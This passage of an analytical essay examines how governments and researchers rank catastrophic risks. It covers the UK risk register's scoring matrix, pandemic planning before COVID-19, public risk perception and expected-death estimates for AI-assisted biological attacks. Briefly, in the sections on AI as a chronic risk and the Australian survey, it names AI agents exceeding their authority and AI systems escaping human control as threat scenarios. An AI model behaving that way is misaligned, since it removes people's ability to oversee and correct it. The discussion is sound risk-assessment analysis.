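| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Officials score likelihood and impact separately, so a risk can get a 1 for likelihood and a 5 for impact. The impact score combines seven kinds of harm, which cover deaths and costs as well as damage to essential services, security and the environment. According to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences have the most influence on that score. Officials then plot each risk on a matrix, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side, so the most serious risks appear towards the top right.

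A score depends heavily on the scenario behind it. In 2025 the register gave a failure of the water supply the lowest impact score, 1 (minor). A year later it gave the same risk the highest, 5 (catastrophic), because further analysis had shown much worse effects on essential services. On the scale for deaths, a rise from 1 to 5 would mean at least 125 times as many.

The two time horizons also distort comparisons, because a risk looks more likely when it is assessed over a longer period. Suppose a cyberattack and a flood each have a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year. The attack scores 3 because its chance within two years is 4 per cent, while the flood scores 4 because its chance within five years is nearly 10 per cent.

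### What the top band hides

The 2025 edition's pandemic scenario involves up to 840,000 deaths. Because the top band starts just above 1,000, the pandemic gets the same score for deaths as an accident that kills 1,001 people, and would get the same score if it killed ten million. Below the top band, each band's upper limit is five times the previous one. If the scale continued this way, 840,000 deaths would score 9 and ten million would score 10.

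The missing levels can put risks in the wrong order. The two in this table are invented:

| Risk | Deaths | Chance within five years | Impact score for deaths | Likelihood score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2,000 | 6% | 5 | 4 | 120 |
| Y | 10 million | 4% | 5 | 3 | 400,000 |

Someone using the matrix would rank X above Y, because X looks equally severe and more likely. But Y ranks first by both expected harm and worst-case severity. A matrix meant to balance these two rules can therefore produce a ranking that neither rule supports.

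The government could answer that the register is meant for emergency planning, not for comparing catastrophes. Every risk in the top band needs serious preparation, and the individual summaries give figures that the scores leave out. This defence is fair as long as planners read the summaries, but it does not help someone who has only the matrix or who uses the bands for another purpose.

Two other features can mislead such a reader. The bands for money rise tenfold at each step while those for deaths rise fivefold, so one death counts the same as £1 million at the bottom of the scale but about £10 million at the start of the top band, where 1,001 deaths count the same as £10 billion. The register also groups some sensitive risks and shows only their average scores. If a group contained an attack that kills five people and one that kills 800,000, they would score 1 and 5 for deaths. The register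 would show the average of 3, which stands for between 41 and 200 deaths and describes neither attack.

### Planning for influenza

Before COVID-19, the classified assessment contained two scenarios for infectious disease in people. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry she chairs, gives the number of deaths each one assumed:

| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
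|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Officials had no scenario between an outbreak that killed at most 1,000 people and a pandemic that killed three-quarters of a million. They based the smaller one on the SARS coronavirus outbreak of 2002 and 2003. Their expert advisers had said an outbreak of that size was likely, but warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. The Department of Health and Social Care still used SARS as its only model, so planners assumed that a new disease other than influenza would not spread widely enough to cause a pandemic.

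The scenarios also made opposite assumptions about the response. The influenza scenario left out all countermeasures because officials thought their effect too hard to predict. The 2019 scenario for emerging diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Nobody considered a pandemic in which contact tracing would still be needed as a first step.

The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, rested on the influenza scenario. It assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5 per cent of those would die, which in a population of 67 million means 837,500 deaths. It aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. The strategy held that Britain would almost certainly be unable to contain a new virus on arrival, and that the government should encourage healthy people to carry on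 as normal for as long as possible. When ministers heard that the country was well prepared, this meant that it should be able to manage that many deaths rather than prevent them.

COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom, far fewer than in the scenario, but the response required measures that the strategy barely covered. The country needed testing, contact tracing and isolation on a huge scale and had no system ready to expand. Ministers abandoned the strategy almost at once, and on 23 March 2020 they ordered people to stay at home, although nobody had studied in advance how this would affect the economy or vulnerable people. A government board noted in 2022 that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25 per cent fall in GDP between February and April 2020, and that the risk assessments still did not fully cover such measures.

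Hallett concludes that the country prepared for the wrong pandemic. She rejects the claim, made by several witnesses and departments, that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. In her view, SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, had made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, including one on the scale of a pandemic. She accepts that influenza was, and remains, the greatest pandemic risk, but thinks it was a mistake to let it represent all the others.

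Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that planning for the effects of a pandemic instead of trying to prevent them was a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong virus. Hancock had an interest in blaming a strategy he had inherited, but his predecessor Jeremy Hunt agreed with him, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed. Extra scenarios would have helped much less if they had all assumed that nobody could stop the disease. But a larger version of the SARS scenario would have made planners consider whether the disease could be stopped, because the existing version already relied on contact tracing.

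### One scenario or several

Deirdre Hine's review of the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic reported unease that people might take a reasonable worst case for a prediction. In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering carried out the first outside review of the government's classified risk assessment and told the government to write a range of scenarios for each risk. That December *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a House of Lords committee report, criticised the assessment for looking only two years ahead and urged the government to build general resilience as well as plan for particular events.

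Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible for the assessment from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that her staff did not have the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. Each scenario does add work, since it needs its own evidence and expert review. But the government could have started with pandemics, which it had long considered among the gravest risks, without writing several scenarios for every risk.

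The Academy also advised officials to consider impact and the country's preparedness when setting priorities, and not to make likelihood the main factor, because they cannot estimate it with confidence for every risk. Hallett agrees that likelihood should carry less weight. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Mark Sedwill, the head of the civil service when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that the government was slow to act because it concentrated too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was.

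This advice moves the register towards worst-case severity, and the history of the pandemic supports it only in part. Officials never wrote a scenario for a coronavirus pandemic, so they did not reject one as too unlikely. If they ignored likelihood, they would have to treat pandemics and much rarer nuclear accidents alike, because both are in the top row of the matrix. The Academy's other criterion, preparedness, is more useful because it directs work to severe risks that the country cannot yet handle, where the next pound is likely to prevent more harm.

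Since then, the government has lengthened the horizon for accidents and natural hazards to five years, set up a Cabinet committee on resilience and brought in outside experts to challenge the classified assessment. Its reply to the inquiry also describes a review of national resilience that it announced in July 2024. The register now lists variations on the pandemic scenario, including a new coronavirus and a sexually transmitted infection, and says that the government plans for five routes of transmission. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) gives a reasonable worst case for each of a set of health risks.

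The main pandemic scenario has changed less. It still assumes that half the population falls ill, that 2.5 per cent of those people die and that no countermeasure reduces transmission. The 2025 edition still describes it as based on an influenza-like illness. The matrix shows pandemics as a single point and omits the variations.

That point also seems too far to the right. Scaled by population, 840,000 British deaths correspond to nearly 100 million worldwide. The World Bank simulations described earlier imply about a 3 per cent chance of a pandemic that deadly within five years, while the register gives 5 to 25 per cent. The comparison is rough, since Britain's population is older than the world's and the simulations allow for countermeasures. But officials may have estimated the chance of any serious pandemic and paired it with the death toll of an extreme one.

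### AI as a chronic risk

The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life, and covers it in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. The 2025 register includes a list of chronic risks, where AI appears under technology and cybersecurity, beside end-to-end encryption and the dominance of global technology companies. The government considers the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective for chronic risks, so AI does not appear on the matrix.

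AI does affect other entries in the register. Since the 2026 update, departments have had to show how chronic risks, including AI, make their acute risks worse. Defence Online (2026) reports that the new edition adds seven risks and that AI is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. In one of the new scenarios, attackers plant destructive software in a water company's control systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* says the attack could cause deaths and recovery would take several months.

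In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office. He did not promise to add any, but said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate AI risk register that includes them. Loss of control is not among the seven additions listed in the guide to the 2026 edition.

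This arrangement makes sense for cyberattacks, because the register already has entries for them and a separate one for AI would count the same harm twice. It works less well for loss of control, which no other entry covers. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and disrupted hospitals or power supplies, that would be a sudden event needing an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. Keeping loss of control in a different register means nobody can compare it with a pandemic or a power grid failure on the same chart.

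### The Australian exercise

Australia has no national risk assessment, so a group there applied the British method to AI. It asked 64 experts in AI and governance about five threats: unreliable AI agents, agents that exceed their authority, misuse of models that anyone can download and modify, wider access to dangerous capabilities, and loss of control. According to the group's summary in The Strategist, *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), the experts estimated the chance that each threat would cause more than nine deaths or more than $20 million of damage in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be if that happened.

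The experts gave first priority to dangerous capabilities, such as help with building biological weapons or carrying out advanced cyberattacks. They put the chance of this threat at 40 to 50 per cent and the harm at 201 to 1,000 deaths, or $2 billion to $20 billion, a year. For loss of control, they put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent. According to the summary, loss of control is comparable to pandemics on the British register in both likelihood and consequence, and all five AI threats rank above some familiar dangers, such as terrorist attacks on public transport.

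The comparison with pandemics is weaker than it sounds because the two likelihoods cover events of different severity. The British score is for a pandemic scenario with 840,000 deaths, while the Australian figure is the chance of any loss of control that kills at least ten people or does equivalent damage. That chance could be 10 to 20 per cent even if a loss of control as severe as the British scenario were far less likely.

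The top band is so wide that a loss of control that killed 1,001 people and one that killed 800,000 would both match a pandemic's score for deaths. The difference determines how the experts' priorities should be ordered. At the middle of each range, dangerous capabilities have a 45 per cent chance of killing 600 people, and loss of control has a 15 per cent chance of happening. Loss of control then has the higher expected harm if it would kill more than 1,800 people, which is only just inside the top band. If the experts meant harm on the scale of a pandemic, they should have put loss of control far ahead.

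British officials would assess the deliberate misuse of AI over two years rather than five. At a constant rate, a 40 to 50 per cent chance over five years becomes 18 to 24 per cent over two, which moves the experts' first priority from the top likelihood band to the one below.

The summary does not show how far the 64 experts disagreed. In Lugar's survey of weapons specialists, disagreement turned out to matter more than the averages. The summary uses the results to argue for new regulation and an Australian AI safety institute. For each threat, between 78 and 93 per cent of the experts judged existing measures inadequate, and that finding depends less on the bands than the comparison with pandemics does.

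### Writing scenarios for AI

AI evaluators who borrow the British method can avoid its main faults with little extra work. One precaution is to write several scenarios for each risk domain, including some of moderate size. Jackson (2026) observes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that much strategic thinking about AI concentrates on extremes, from human extinction to radical abundance. He describes four futures in between, in which frequent accidents offset part of AI's benefits. Most of these accidents cost between millions and billions of dollars, well short of a national catastrophe.

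Suppose a team writes three scenarios for one domain, each with an invented chance of happening within five years:

| Scenario | Deaths | Chance | Impact score for deaths | Likelihood score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 30% | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 2% | 5 | 3 | 40 |
| Large | 500,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 1 | 500 |

The team would record only 40 of the 546 expected deaths if it kept just the medium scenario. Keeping just the large one would capture most of the expected harm, but the team might never prepare for the event most likely to happen. It may not need a separate test for each scenario, because the same capability may contribute to all three. The British government similarly plans for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services.

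Each scenario should also state which safeguards it assumes. An evaluator who tests one domain with a model's filters off and another with them on will repeat the mistake of comparing uncontained influenza with contained SARS.

Likelihood and confidence need separate entries. The British register plots each risk as a point, with lines on either side to show how uncertain its scores are. Two AI domains might both have a best estimate of 5 per cent for likelihood, one based on hundreds of recorded incidents and the other on a few experts whose answers ranged from 0.1 to 30 per cent. The second domain should not be ranked lower because its evidence is weak, and it may be worth testing first, since the result is more likely to change the ranking.

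The simplest fix is to extend the impact scale upwards in the same fivefold steps. The medium scenario in the table would still score 5, and the large one would rise to 8.

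## What the public fears, from nuclear power to AI

Specialists and officials did most of the ranking in the cases so far. In the late 1970s, a group of psychologists in Oregon, including Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic, asked members of the public to rank risks. Many ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, although it killed few people in an ordinary year. The psychologists attributed this largely to a quality they called dread. Researchers have since used parts of their method to study public opinion about AI, and people seem to worry less about the worst case than the nuclear results would suggest.

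### Thirty hazards and nine questions

The first study, in 1978, involved 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. They judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and vaccination to handguns and nuclear power. Those who judged risk ranked the 30 by the risk of dying, gave the safest a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the safest. Everyone then rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine further questions. *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 follow-up, reported how students, members of a business club, more League members and a small group of professional risk assessors judged the same hazards.

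The table lists the nine questions and where people placed nuclear power on each. The last column shows how much of this an analyst would use to calculate expected deaths.

| Question | Nuclear power | Use in calculating expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do people take the risk voluntarily? | Involuntary | None |
| Does death come at once or later? | Later | None, unless later deaths count for less |
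| Do those exposed know the risk? | Unknown | None |
| Does science know the risk? | Unknown | Widens the margin of error |
| Can skill or care protect you? | Uncontrollable | None |
| Is the risk old or new? | New | Widens the margin of error |
| Does it kill one at a time or many at once? | Many at once | None, unless the analyst is averse to catastrophe |
| Can people think about it calmly? | Gut-level dread | None |
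| If something goes wrong, will it be fatal? | Fatal | Raises the toll |

Many of these answers are correlated. Hazards that people call new, for example, also tend to be ones they think science understands poorly. The psychologists averaged each group's ratings for every hazard, calculated how strongly each pair of questions was correlated across the 30 hazards, and used factor analysis to find that two underlying scores, dread and the unknown, could summarize all nine ratings. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems catastrophic, fatal and frightening, and high on the unknown if it seems new, delayed in its effects and poorly understood.

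The two factors have lasted, though their contents have shifted. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study online with a varied group of about 75 Americans. It found almost the same order of risks and the same two factors, but dread now had more influence and depended more on whether people had chosen the risk and could control it. In 1978, voluntariness had been part of the unknown factor. When other researchers asked Americans about COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines, control and voluntariness formed a third factor in half of the cases.

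### Where nuclear power stood

In the 1979 study, the League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30. The business club ranked it eighth and the experts twentieth. The experts' scores matched yearly deaths so closely that the psychologists concluded the experts treated risk and yearly deaths as the same thing. None of the nine ratings helped to explain the experts' scores. Lay scores correlated only moderately with yearly deaths, but closely with dread and the likelihood of a fatal outcome.

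Lay people thought a bad year for nuclear power would be terrible, though they did not necessarily think it killed many people in a normal year. Almost 40 per cent gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter gave answers that implied at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study's largest estimate was 3,300 deaths, not counting later cancers.

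A nuclear disaster that killed 100,000 people would have to happen every two years to match the expected harm from cars, which killed about 50,000 Americans a year at the time. Under the formula for catastrophe aversion, with an exponent of 1.2, one every 20 years would be enough (50,000 ÷ 100,000^1.2 = 0.05 a year). With an exponent of 1.5, one every 630 years would be enough. People who ranked nuclear power as riskier than cars therefore expected frequent disasters, gave large ones a lot of extra weight, or cared about something besides the number of deaths.

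*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) summarizes research showing that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted its risk reduced and strictly regulated, whereas experts' views of risk had little to do with dread. These relationships are between group averages for different hazards, so they do not show that the more frightened of two people will want stricter rules. They also do not show that dread comes first, since people may dread a technology because they already think it is dangerous.

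In Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey, nuclear power came second with an average risk score of 64, behind handguns at 77 and ahead of cars at 50.

### The same method applied to AI

The closest equivalent for AI is a German survey reported in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). It included 1,100 people recruited to resemble the German population and 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 short statements about AI's future, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat", for likelihood within ten years, risk, benefit and overall value.

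On a scale from −100 to 100, the public gave risk an average score of 35 and the researchers gave it 19. For benefit, the public's average was −5 and the researchers' was 15. The two groups largely agreed on which developments were more likely, with a correlation of 0.73, but they disagreed about some of the most extreme developments. The public thought it more likely than the researchers did that AI would destroy humanity, escape human control or make people lonely. The researchers thought it more likely that AI would improve health and that it would favour certain groups of people.

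The survey compares the public with people who work on AI, who are not necessarily experts in measuring harm. The team found these researchers through its own contacts and published email addresses, and 11 of them said they had only basic knowledge of AI. The risk scores measure risk to the respondent personally. The survey also asked about risk to society, but the team dropped those answers because they were so similar to the answers about personal risk.

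Brauner and colleagues also did not ask about dread itself, and nobody appears to have published ratings of specific AI harms on all nine of the original questions. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for particular tasks, found that most research concerns health, consumer behaviour and finance, and identified familiarity, trust and privacy as the main influences on risk perception. Going by the wording of the nine questions, loss of control and AI-assisted biological attacks would probably score near nuclear power, because they are new, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. Fraud, privacy breaches and job losses would probably seem familiar and rarely fatal. This is a guess, and should not be relied on, because the factors shifted in the pandemic surveys.

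### What worries people most

In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, participants were more concerned about immediate harms from AI, such as job loss and discrimination, than about extinction, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities. If they had ranked the harms by their worst case, extinction would have come first. Emma Hoes, one of the researchers, said in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically distract people from present ones.

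Other surveys suggest similar priorities. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) reviews earlier research in which Americans and Europeans worried about privacy, lost jobs and weaker human oversight. It warns that national averages can hide groups with quite different worries. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* cites research in which 87 per cent of people in Britain were concerned about deepfakes (fabricated recordings and images) affecting elections. It also cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 58 per cent of people worldwide were concerned about telling true from false in online news. Business executives in 67 of the 116 countries the forum surveyed ranked misinformation among the ten greatest risks.

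People can say they are concerned about everything, so their concern is only a rough guide to what they want addressed first. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at a Harvard talk on the subject. Afterwards, 96 per cent of those who answered agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority, but they could agree without putting it ahead of anything else. The audience had also chosen to attend. Its median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent during the event, and people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. A ranking based on such answers could depend on which speaker people had heard most recently.

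Public fears about AI differ from those about nuclear power in the 1970s, when the public worried about the worst case while experts counted yearly deaths. With AI, large groups of the public put more ordinary harms first, while most leading companies' safety policies cover biological or chemical weapons and few list manipulation. This doesn't show that the public is calculating expected harm, since no survey described here asked people to estimate how much damage each harm would do. People may worry about losing their jobs because they can easily imagine it happening to them.

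### Dread as an error

Cass Sunstein has a less flattering explanation for the nuclear results, which he called probability neglect in a 2002 article. He argued that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people concentrate on how bad it would be and hardly respond to how likely it is. One experiment he relied on, by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of either losing $20 or receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. To avoid the loss, the typical answer was $1 if the chance was 1 per cent and $18 if it was 99 per cent. To avoid the shock, the typical answer rose from $7 to $10, an increase of less than half for a chance 99 times as high.

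A government that set its priorities from answers like these would come close to ranking risks by worst-case severity. Sunstein would rather the government gave people accurate information than spent heavily on an unlikely danger because people feared it. But he accepts that fear is itself a harm and can cause other harms.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) found that the German public's ratings of risk and benefit explained 96 per cent of the differences in how positively it viewed the 71 AI developments, while likelihood had no significant effect. This is little evidence for or against probability neglect, because the question about value told people to assume that the development had come true, and anyone who followed that instruction would ignore likelihood. The public also thought human extinction likelier than the researchers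 did, which is a disagreement about probability rather than indifference to it. Fear may have raised the public's estimates, but a survey that questions people only once cannot show that.

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, argues in *Worst Case Scenarios* (2004) that most people struggle to keep in mind both how terrible an event would be and how unlikely it is, so they focus on one. People who are already angry or afraid focus on the severity and demand protection, while apathetic people focus on the low probability and do nothing. Undecided people tend to focus on whichever the speaker neglects. Sandman describes American factories that had to tell their neighbours about their worst possible accident. The neighbours dwelt on how many people it could kill when managers insisted that it was very unlikely, but when managers dwelt on the deaths, someone soon suggested that the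 accident was unlikely.

Sandman's evidence is mostly his own experience with clients, many of whom wanted to calm the public. But if he is right, dread does not always make people exaggerate the worst case, and people who feel no dread may ignore a serious one.

### Dread as a judgment about values

Slovic reads the same surveys differently. He accepts that lay people often lack information, but he argues that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that death counts leave out. People may object to a risk because nobody asked for their consent, they cannot protect themselves, or others get the benefits. They may also think a disaster is worse than its death toll indicates.

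These reasons can change a ranking even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose bad advice from chatbots kills 1,000 people a year who chose to use them, while AI-assisted attacks kill an expected 600 a year who had no say. Chatbots rank first by expected deaths, but if a death from an imposed risk counts double, the attacks rank first, with 1,200 against 1,000. Some of the chatbot users may also be children whose choice should not count as consent. The weight of two is as debatable as the exponent in the formula for catastrophe aversion, but treating all deaths alike is also a choice of weight, with imposed and chosen risks both weighted at one.

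Newness deserves some weight for a more practical reason. Slovic points out that a small accident in an unfamiliar technology can be a warning of worse to come, while people learn little from a train crash. Three Mile Island was such a warning, even though it killed few people or none.

We can tell whether a ranking reflects an error or a value by correcting people's information and seeing whether the ranking changes. Suppose League members had learned the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities and believed them. Slovic's reading would fit them better if they still put nuclear power above cars, and Sunstein's would fit better if they moved it down the list. The 1979 answers partly support both readings. The nine ratings show that people objected to more than the number of deaths, but many also expected death tolls far above the official worst case. They had some reason to distrust the official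 figures, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own reviewers also distrusted.

Adding a general score for dread to a ranking of AI risks would be a mistake under either reading. The score would mix fear based on wrong probabilities with objections to unfair or imposed risks, and it would count catastrophic potential twice if the team doing the ranking already gives extra weight to large events. Listing consent, control and the distribution of harm separately would preserve what Slovic values and let others dispute the weight given to each.

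### Does dread decide what gets tested?

No study appears to have tested whether dread influences which AI domains evaluators choose. Slovic's finding about regulation concerns what the public wanted, not what regulators did. The best-documented influence in the cases above is in nuclear history, where worry about how the public would react to a worst-case death toll helped bring about Rasmussen's study, though his team chose which accidents to examine.

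The risks covered by AI companies' policies only partly fit the idea of dread. Biological weapons are covered most often, as it would predict. Cyberattacks are covered almost as often, although they are familiar and seldom kill anyone. The public also rated loss of control as more likely than AI researchers did, yet only half of the policies cover automated AI research, which is one way it might happen.

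Companies may have chosen biological weapons because the worst case is so large, because governments asked about them, or because evaluators can measure whether a model helps with laboratory work. Dread could also have shaped the lists through specialists. Saeri and colleagues found that specialists' stated concerns do not always match their own severity ratings. Most companies give no reasons for their lists, so their policies don't show whether dread influenced the choice.

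Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at cases where dread and severity differ. A radiological "dirty bomb" is frightening but would probably kill far fewer people than a pandemic. A long power grid failure could kill a great many people, but most people are calm about power cuts. If companies put more work into testing whether their models help with dirty bombs than whether they help with attacks on the grid, and neither test were easier to build, dread would explain the difference better than worst-case severity.

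## AI-assisted biological attacks: from test results to expected deaths

Almost every leading AI company's safety policy covers biological or chemical weapons, and a deliberately started pandemic could kill more people than most other misuses of AI. That is enough to put biological attacks near the top of a worst-case ranking. Ranking them by expected harm also requires estimating how many people could carry out an attack, how many would try, and how much AI would change both numbers. Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, made such estimates in 2025, and a laboratory trial has since measured part of what he had to guess.

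His figures cover only individuals and very small groups who make a virus to start an epidemic. They leave out governments, larger terrorist groups and weapons that do not spread from person to person. Most past attacks used agents of this last kind, such as anthrax or ricin. He cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism in the fifty years to 2019.

### Six numbers

Righetti multiplies six quantities:

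expected deaths per year = people × share able to make a virus × share who get past other obstacles × share who try each year × chance of an epidemic × deaths if one starts

An epidemic here means at least 10,000 deaths. Righetti estimates the number of people from education and income statistics and the number of deaths from natural pandemics, and he considers the evidence for both good. He considers it poor for the share of people who would try. To estimate how many could succeed in the laboratory, he also had to guess how soon attackers would give up. He assumed that only a third of those who worked for one month would work for three, and checked this against studies of dieting and gym membership.

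He then asked what would change if AI systems passed two tests. In the first, a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists scores 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

The table shows his inputs before and after AI passes both tests. The last column is the product of the others.

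| Group | People | Able to make a virus | Get past other obstacles | Try each year, per million | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.0060 → 0.0121 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

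(Righetti's tables label the 67 and 26 per cent as the shares who would be stopped. They must be the shares who get through, because 26 per cent is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of the 10 to 70 per cent he gives elsewhere for success.)

The total is 0.008 attacks a year without the AI and 0.057 with it. Righetti puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at 20 per cent, so the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.16 to 1.1 per cent. His published figures, from 100,000 simulations with a range for each input, are almost the same: 0.15 and 1.05 per cent. On the British risk register, this increase would raise the likelihood score from 2 to 3, while the score for deaths would stay at its maximum.

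Without the AI, about three-quarters of the risk comes from people with PhDs, although they make up less than a thousandth of the population in the model. With the AI, 60 per cent comes from science graduates. The model assumes that graduates and others become twice as willing to attack once they know that AI improves their chances. Nearly half of the increase in risk depends on this assumption, which no capability evaluation can check. If their willingness stayed the same, the probability would rise to about 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent.

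### 14,000, 26,000 or 65,000 deaths

Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year at baseline, with a 90 per cent range of 146 to 35,000, and 14,000 in the AI scenario, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000. He assumes that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. But with that death toll, a 0.15 per cent annual chance of an epidemic at baseline gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, and a 1.05 per cent chance in the AI scenario gives about 26,000. Both are nearly twice the figures he reports.

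The figures don't match because they are different kinds of average. Righetti describes the 2.5 million as a mean, which is about right. If 90 per cent of possible death tolls lie between 100,000 and 10 million on a log-normal curve, the median is 1 million and the mean is 2.7 million. His death totals are medians. His main chart plots the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and he describes the 2,000 as a median when he tests how the result responds to changes in the inputs. Each simulation uses one set of guesses to calculate an average number of deaths per year, and the headline figure is the median of those averages.

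A domain can rank lower by its median estimate than by its mean. Suppose a team thinks biological attacks will kill an average of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people a year, and considers the three equally likely. The median is 10,000 and the mean is 37,000. If another domain kills an undisputed 20,000 people a year, the team would rank biological attacks second by the median and first by the mean. Expected harm is usually defined as the mean, which weights each possible death toll by its probability. The median would still be 10,000 if the highest estimate were 10 million.

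Righetti does not publish the mean, but his ranges give a rough idea of it. For a log-normal curve:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(upper end of the 90% range ÷ lower end) ÷ 3.29

In the AI scenario, the annual probability ranges from 0.15 to 12.75 per cent, a factor of 85. This gives a σ of 1.35 and a mean of 2.6 per cent, about 2.5 times the median. Multiplying that mean by 2.5 million deaths gives 65,000 expected deaths a year.

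| Calculation | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the simulations (published) | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Median probability × mean deaths | 3,750 | 26,000 |
| Mean probability × mean deaths (approximate) | 8,600 | 65,000 |

The choice affects policy as well as the ranking. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, using $8.75 million per life, and concludes that AI with these abilities would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. With the approximate means, the increase is about 56,000 deaths, or $500 billion.

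When we rank by the mean, a wider range moves the domain up the list, as doubt about the probability did for the invented domain C. A sceptic could object that a domain shouldn't rank higher because we know less about it. This is a reason to prefer cheap research that might narrow the range over expensive measures based on its upper end. But using the median would ignore the most dangerous possibilities because they are less likely than not, which defeats the purpose of estimating expected harm.

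In the World Bank simulations described earlier, natural pandemics kill an expected 2.5 million people a year, nearly forty times even the highest of these figures. A worst-case ranking could not show that difference, because natural and deliberate pandemics could both kill hundreds of millions of people or more.

### What the reviewers thought

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the estimates and supplied their own. In their combined median, the annual probability rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000, with a range of 550 to 250,000 deaths in the AI scenario. Righetti's abstract on GovAI's website gives the same probabilities as the reviewers but about 10,000 deaths.

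The six specialists, taken on their own, expected a smaller effect. Their median probability tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, but their median death toll rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Dividing the death toll by the probability gives 2.5 million deaths per epidemic without the AI and 1.2 million with it, although nothing in the scenario makes epidemics milder. The specialists gave a separate final judgment for each quantity, and the medians of separate answers need not be consistent with each other.

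The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is also weaker support than it seems. They had read his draft and reasoning before they answered. They also disagreed more than the medians show, since some of their ranges did not overlap.

Righetti's third scenario adds AI that helps discover dangerous new viruses. He raises the deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million, which brings the total to 52,000 expected deaths a year. The specialists' median estimate for this scenario was higher, at 68,000. Most of the additional harm comes from deadlier epidemics, since the yearly probability rises only from 1.05 to 1.3 per cent. The most extreme epidemics again have a large effect on the average. When Righetti compared published estimates of pandemic severity, excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people cut the average toll from 1–4.5 million to 0.4–1.1 million.

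### Forecasts with and without safeguards

A larger survey asked about a broader risk. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.)

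| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

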